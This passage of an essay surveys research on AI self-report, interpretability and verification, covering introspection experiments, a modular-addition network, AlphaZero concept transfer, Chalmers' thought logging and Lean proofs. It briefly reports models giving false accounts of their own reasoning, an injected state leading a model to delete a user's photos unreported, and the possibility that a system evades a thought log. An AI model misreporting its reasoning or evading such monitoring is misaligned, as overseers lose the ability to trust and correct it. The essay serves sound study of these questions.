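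A system may reliably detect a disturbance in its own processing without being able to identify its content or cause. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could often tell that something was wrong but not what it was, and then guessed common words such as "apple". Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing and only told a model, in its prompt, that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two models that had done well on Lindsey's test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. They still couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart when offered "a manipulated prompt" as a separate answer.

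More capable models may do better. Lindsey injected an unrelated concept into Claude models as they read a sentence, and found that they could name the concept while still copying the sentence correctly. This suggests that they could sometimes tell a thought from a text. In another test, he put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, the model accepted the word as its own choice. Like the people with the swapped photographs, it could claim a choice it had not made, but it did so by consulting its earlier internal state.

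### Information that never reaches the report

The success of a self-report also depends on how easy the information is to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity for one of nine sentences. They then compared the model's answers about which sentence was altered with those of a probe, a simple program trained to read the model's activity. Early in the model's training, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. By the end of the model's training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

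The model had learned to report something that had been easy to read inside it almost from the start. The probe beat chance even on an untrained network with random weights. The finished model's score also fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change at a later stage of its processing. A good score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model could report its reasons, which may be much harder to find.

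Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found the opposite problem, a state that strongly affected a model's behaviour but hardly ever appeared in its reports. When he injected a pattern associated with descriptions of pain, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs instead of turning on a desk lamp in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% under a pattern associated with sadness. The model never reported in 2,880 trials that the injected state was pain, although a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy.

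The experiment does not address whether the model felt anything. The information was present, and two smaller models learned to report it perfectly after training on examples. They had probably never needed to put it into words before. This is like the addition example, but here the lack of self-knowledge matters to other people, because a user would want to know about a state that makes a model delete photographs.

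### What a thinker needs to know about itself

A system that reported every step of its reasoning would have to take further steps to make the report, and then report those too, so some of its steps must go unreported. An intelligent system can also work without a proof of its own consistency, as mathematicians always have, and without knowing which program it runs. The shoppers and Claude 3.5 Haiku show that it often doesn't need to know what caused its choices or how it reached its answers.

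It is harder to do without some sign of whether one knows the answer. A thinker that can't tell a memory from a guess doesn't know when to look something up, ask for help or say "don't know". This ability doesn't require language. In 2001 Robert Hampton let rhesus monkeys decline a memory test for a less attractive reward. They did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not refuse, which suggests that they declined when they had forgotten. The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that such animals have thoughts about their own memories, since a weak memory might make a monkey hesitate without any such thought. The monkeys' success doesn't depend on whether he is right.

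A thinker also benefits from knowing what it has concluded and why. Perlis's forgetful reasoner could not look for other beliefs that rested on the same mistake, because it no longer knew why it had thought that Tweety could fly. But a thinker doesn't have to get this knowledge by introspection. A model that kept notes on its answers in every conversation could check them for contradictions, or another system could check them.

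## How to judge whether an AI system is understood

Whether people understand a system is a separate question from whether the system understands anything. Engineers understand a pocket calculator completely, though hardly anyone thinks that it understands arithmetic. A five-year-old understands her native language, but linguists still can't fully explain how she does it. Someone deciding how far to rely on an AI system needs to know how well people understand it, and there are four ways to test this:

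- Prediction: people work out what the system believes and wants, and use this to predict what it will do. This works only if its beliefs and goals are consistent enough to favour one action over the opposite.
- Mechanism: people explain the internal steps that produce its behaviour, using concepts they can grasp. This works only if the system is interpretable.
- Self-report: the system tells people what it is doing and why. This works only if it has self-access, and only if it is honest.
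- Checking: people confirm that its outputs are correct, whatever produced them. This requires none of those properties. It can give people good reason to rely on an output, but it doesn't explain how the system arrived at it.

A small network from 2023 is a useful case for comparing the tests, because researchers worked out in unusual detail how it operates.

### Addition on a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add numbers modulo 113. Totals start again from 0 when they reach 113, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 30 gives 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it got almost all the others right too, so it must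 have found a general method.

The network added two numbers as if turning a pointer around a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, 14 marks at a time. Moving the pointer 100 times represents 100, and moving it 30 more times adds 30. The pointer ends up where 17 moves would have put it, because every 113 moves bring it back to the start. A schoolchild would instead add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary.

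The network doesn't store the pointer's angle. It stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which give the position of the pointer's tip, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The network then compares the final position with the position for each possible answer from 0 to 112, and gives each answer a score that is highest when the two positions match. One dial does not separate the answers clearly. The right answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998, because it is eight moves of 14 marks further on, and those add up to 112, one mark short of a full turn. The network therefore uses five dials, whose pointers move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks at a time, and adds up their scores. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores only about 1.4. Each dial's score rises and falls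 in a wave as the possible answer changes, and all five waves peak together only at the right answer.

The researchers discovered the method after noticing regular waves in the numbers inside the network. The waves could have been a by-product of some other method, so the researchers tested their explanation by changing the network. When they removed any one of the five waves from the network's output, its error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five waves, its error fell by 70%. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple wave formulas without affecting its accuracy. If the explanation had been wrong, the last two changes should have made the network perform worse.

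### The four tests on one network

An observer can predict almost all of the trained network's answers by assuming that it knows arithmetic and wants to give the right total. But she could predict a table of all 12,769 answers equally well the same way, so her success is little evidence of how the network works. During training, the network began building its dials after about 1,400 passes through the training sums, but its answers to new sums did not improve until about 9,400. Between those points, an observer who saw only its answers would have wrongly thought that it was just memorising.

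Her method also depends on consistency. If the network answered 17 to "100 + 30" and 25 to "30 + 100", no single belief about the total would fit both answers.

The network passes the mechanism test, although nobody would teach addition this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that only match a model's outputs from those that also match its internal steps. The schoolchild's method gives the right outputs but doesn't involve waves, so unlike the explanation in terms of dials, it cannot predict what happens when someone removes a wave from the network.

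An unfamiliar method can therefore use concepts people already know. This was an easy case, however, because mathematicians had known about sines and cosines for centuries. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and larger mechanisms for much harder tasks.

An explanation of one network may not apply to another that gives the same answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led networks to learn quite different mechanisms for modular addition. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a type of network that generates images) that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *A Philosophical Introduction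 to Language Models* (2024) points out that the basic idea is to represent numbers as rotations, and that sines and cosines are only a way to do this. Networks could share that idea and still differ in the details.

Nobody can apply the self-report test to the addition network, because its only outputs are the numbers from 0 to 112. Yet people understand it far better than they understand most systems that can produce language. Claude 3.5 Haiku can describe how it adds, but it describes a method it doesn't use. People can therefore understand a system without a self-report, and they need some other test to find out whether a self-report is true.

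The easiest test of this network is to check every answer. A computer can check all 12,769 sums in moments, and anyone who had done this could use the network to add without knowing that it contained any dials. This works because there are few possible questions and people have another way to find the answers. Most AI systems can be given far too many different questions for anyone to check them all.

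### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also test their understanding of a system by trying to learn its concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself.

AlphaZero considers many sequences of moves before it chooses one. The researchers compared the sequences it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for simple patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, they used only positions where two versions of the program, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move.

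They then filtered the candidates for concepts that were both teachable and new to people. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new to people, they compared how accurately they could reconstruct it from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games worked better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates and left fewer than 2% of the original ones.

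Four leading grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and afterwards tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each player had four puzzles per concept in each round, on three or four concepts, so the published percentages correspond to these scores:

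| Player | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could chase it away, then moved it to that square. The detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, this weakness made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what provoking the pawn achieved. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

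The study is too small to show how well people can learn such concepts. If every player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have had a one in sixteen chance of improving together. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. However, the scores might understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

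The comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores, because a player could learn to imitate AlphaZero's choices without seeing the reasons for them. But Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying.

The results support the claim that people can learn some of what a superhuman system has learned. They can't show that people could learn all of it, because the researchers looked only for patterns of one simple mathematical kind and had discarded those that another network failed to learn. Many of the discarded patterns probably applied to only one position, but some may have been real concepts that were too hard to teach.

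### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

Knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to know what it is trying to do. Suppose a bank's AI system has active concepts for a certain group of people and for refusing a loan. It might believe that banks often refuse loans to this group, or it might aim to refuse them itself. Chalmers (2025) uses this kind of case in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* to argue that researchers should look for a system's propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside.

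The philosopher David Chalmers calls the aim "thought logging". A separate program would read a system's internal states and keep a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square would win, a new goal of moving it there, and then the move. Thought logging combines two of the tests, because it takes its evidence from the mechanism and produces a list of beliefs and goals that people can use for prediction. Davidson's interpreter had only a speaker's behaviour as evidence, while Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a person. Nobody will ever know that much about a person, but researchers can know almost everything about the computations inside an AI system.

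No log could be complete, because a system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or pigs can fly, and endlessly many similar things. The log would have to be limited to attitudes that were active or important. If the system had alien concepts, some entries would need a new notation. Chalmers also warns that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade the log.

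A harder problem is deciding what makes an internal state the belief that it is raining. Philosophers have looked both at what normally causes a state and at what the state leads the system to do, but they have no complete theory. What a state means may also depend on the system's surroundings, which nobody can discover by looking only at its insides. Chalmers reviews four existing methods, and all of them fall short:

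- Probes can read which squares hold black or white pieces from the activity of a network that plays the board game Othello. When researchers changed the activity for one square, the network's moves changed to suit. But people can train a probe only if they already know the right answers, and it is unclear how to train one to find goals.
- Researchers can edit what seems to be a single belief. After one such edit, a language model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. But when they gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".
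- A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, can break a model's activity down into millions of features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. This reveals concepts more readily than beliefs. Features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model was planning to kill people or resolving not to.
- Many models write out their reasoning in sentences, which is already the right form for a log. But what they write is often false or incomplete.

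These methods have so far explained only parts of large models. In 2024, researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models. Claude did the interpreting, and just under half the features seemed interpretable. People might still be unable to explain half of the model's behaviour, because those features may affect it less than the others do. Ferrara's 2026 probe could tell a pattern for pain from one for sadness inside Qwen2.5-32B almost perfectly, but that is a single distinction in a model that can discuss a wide range of subjects.

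A better way to measure how much an explanation covers is to remove the parts of the system it doesn't account for and test how well the system still performs. The addition network performed better after this removal. If a large model instead lost most of its abilities, the explanation would have missed most of what mattered, however many features had sensible labels.

Fragmentation also complicates thought logging. Suppose a system judges a drug safe in pregnancy when a question is worded one way and unsafe when it is worded another way. A log with a single list of beliefs would contain both judgements, so nobody could use it to predict the next answer. Chalmers suggests that such a system makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people.

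A log of momentary judgements would still be possible, since it could record each one with the time and the question. To help people predict the system, it would also need to record which wordings led to which judgement. If there were a pattern, people could still predict the system, though they would need a longer log; without a pattern, the log would only show what the system had already done. Fragmented goals would be more dangerous than fragmented beliefs, because a system could have harmless goals in every situation people had tested and a harmful one in an untested situation.

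Chalmers thinks one kind of consistency will remain even in very unfamiliar systems. Anything with a goal will tend to do what it believes will achieve that goal, since this is plausibly part of what it means to have goals and beliefs. This is a modest version of the principle of charity. If a system lacked this connection, it would have no beliefs or goals to log, but people might still be able to explain its mechanism. For example, the dials explain how the addition network reaches its answers whether or not it believes anything.

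### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Checking works best in mathematics. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in such detail that a computer can verify every step. People who rely on the result don't need to understand the system that found the proof, because the theorem would be just as true if that system were completely opaque, contradicted itself in conversation and gave false accounts of its methods.

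They do have to understand what it has proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone who writes this in Lean can easily forget to exclude zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and no proof of it will pass. A different slip could make a statement too easy to prove, so its proof would pass but show less than readers thought.

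OpenAI supplied Lean code with 290 of the papers it released in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though Xena notes that OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a lesser result. For many of the other papers, nobody had systematically compared the code with the text, though Xena gives no reason to expect problems.

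Checking that a formal statement matches its intended meaning can be difficult. The AI company Axiom has produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of them define unusual structures called sporadic groups, and the Xena blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, since a list with a mistake in it would probably be false and so have no proof, but it means people are relying on the proof to judge whether the theorem was stated correctly.

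Trusting a proof also doesn't mean trusting the system that wrote it. When Anthropic asked the same author to examine 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran the code in an isolated part of his computer in case it deleted his files. He made no claims about the proof until he had seen the code pass its checks, which required a much larger computer.

Many mathematicians want more than assurance. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration in September 2026, reproduced in full in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify these ideas,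 ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that producing many results without this work could harm mathematics.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but replies that what counts as understanding has changed before. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, and no one person can fully absorb it. Nguyen expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs collectively, as they have this one.

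Nguyen's example shows that mathematicians can divide the understanding of a long proof among themselves, but not that they will keep up when proofs arrive by the hundred. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is generally optimistic about AI but warns that rushing to put all of mathematics into computer-checked form could do lasting damage. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October papers, promised to improve the explanations in future releases.

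Better explanations would help people understand the theorems, but not necessarily the system that proved them. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a proof is valid whether or not anyone understands the system that produced it. It matters much more when a system acts on its own. A company could check a thousand of the system's proofs and still not know what the system would do with access to the company's bank account.

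### What a failed test means

Suppose people cannot predict a system from its beliefs and goals, explain its mechanism or get a reliable account from it. Deutsch would say they have not yet found a good explanation, and anyone who accepts Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture would expect one to exist. Davidson or Dennett might say the system has no beliefs to discover because it is too incoherent. Nagel and McGinn would take seriously the possibility that the system makes sense but human minds cannot grasp it.

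These diagnoses also affect whether the system counts as intelligent. A philosopher who thinks consistency is part of what thinking is could treat failed predictions as evidence that the system doesn't think. One who regards consistency as an artefact of human reasoning could reply that predicting from beliefs was the wrong test for the system.

A change to the addition network shows how easily people could choose the wrong diagnosis. Suppose someone removed the dials whose pointers move 35 and 52 marks at a time and added a little random noise to the scores. For 100 + 30, before the noise, the right answer, 17, would score 3, 9 and 25 would each score 2.8, and no other answer would score more than 2.3. The noise would sometimes make the network answer 9 or 25.

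An observer who saw only these answers might conclude that the network had no stable estimate of the total. Its error-incoherence would be high, because most of its error would come from variation between attempts. But someone who knew about the remaining dials could predict that nearly every wrong answer would be exactly 8 too high or too low, so the observer would have mistaken their own lack of a good explanation for a flaw in the network.

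The three diagnoses lead to different expectations, which researchers can test:

| What researchers try | If the explanation is poor | If the system is incoherent | If the limit is in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question many times and in different wordings | Any variation follows a pattern | The answers vary without a pattern | Any variation follows a pattern |
| Train a simpler AI system to predict the answers | It succeeds | It fails | It succeeds |
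| Give people new explanations, more examples and more time | They improve | They do not improve | They stop improving while AI learners continue |

The AI system in the second row has to be simpler than the original because an exact copy could predict the answers by repeating the same calculations, which would reveal no pattern. Researchers should also switch off any setting that makes the original choose its words at random, or they may mistake the randomness for incoherence. If the simpler system fails, it may only be too weak or have been given too few examples, so researchers should try several simpler systems before attributing the failure to the original.

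When people fail to understand an AI system, the hardest cause to establish is a limit in people themselves. One concept in the AlphaZero study passed the teachability test, meaning that another network could learn it. But a grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the concept missed its move in a different puzzle afterwards. Nagel would expect this result, but the player had studied only a few examples. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or may need more examples. To find out which, researchers could give several players many more puzzles and let them try their own moves against AlphaZero. If the players still failed, researchers could try to break the concept into smaller steps and teach each one separately.

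The diagnosis may also differ from one part of a system to another. A language model could add numbers by a method that people understand, give erratic answers about the safety of drugs, and judge chess positions using a concept that nobody has managed to learn. People could then rely on its sums, check its medical advice, and keep studying its chess.
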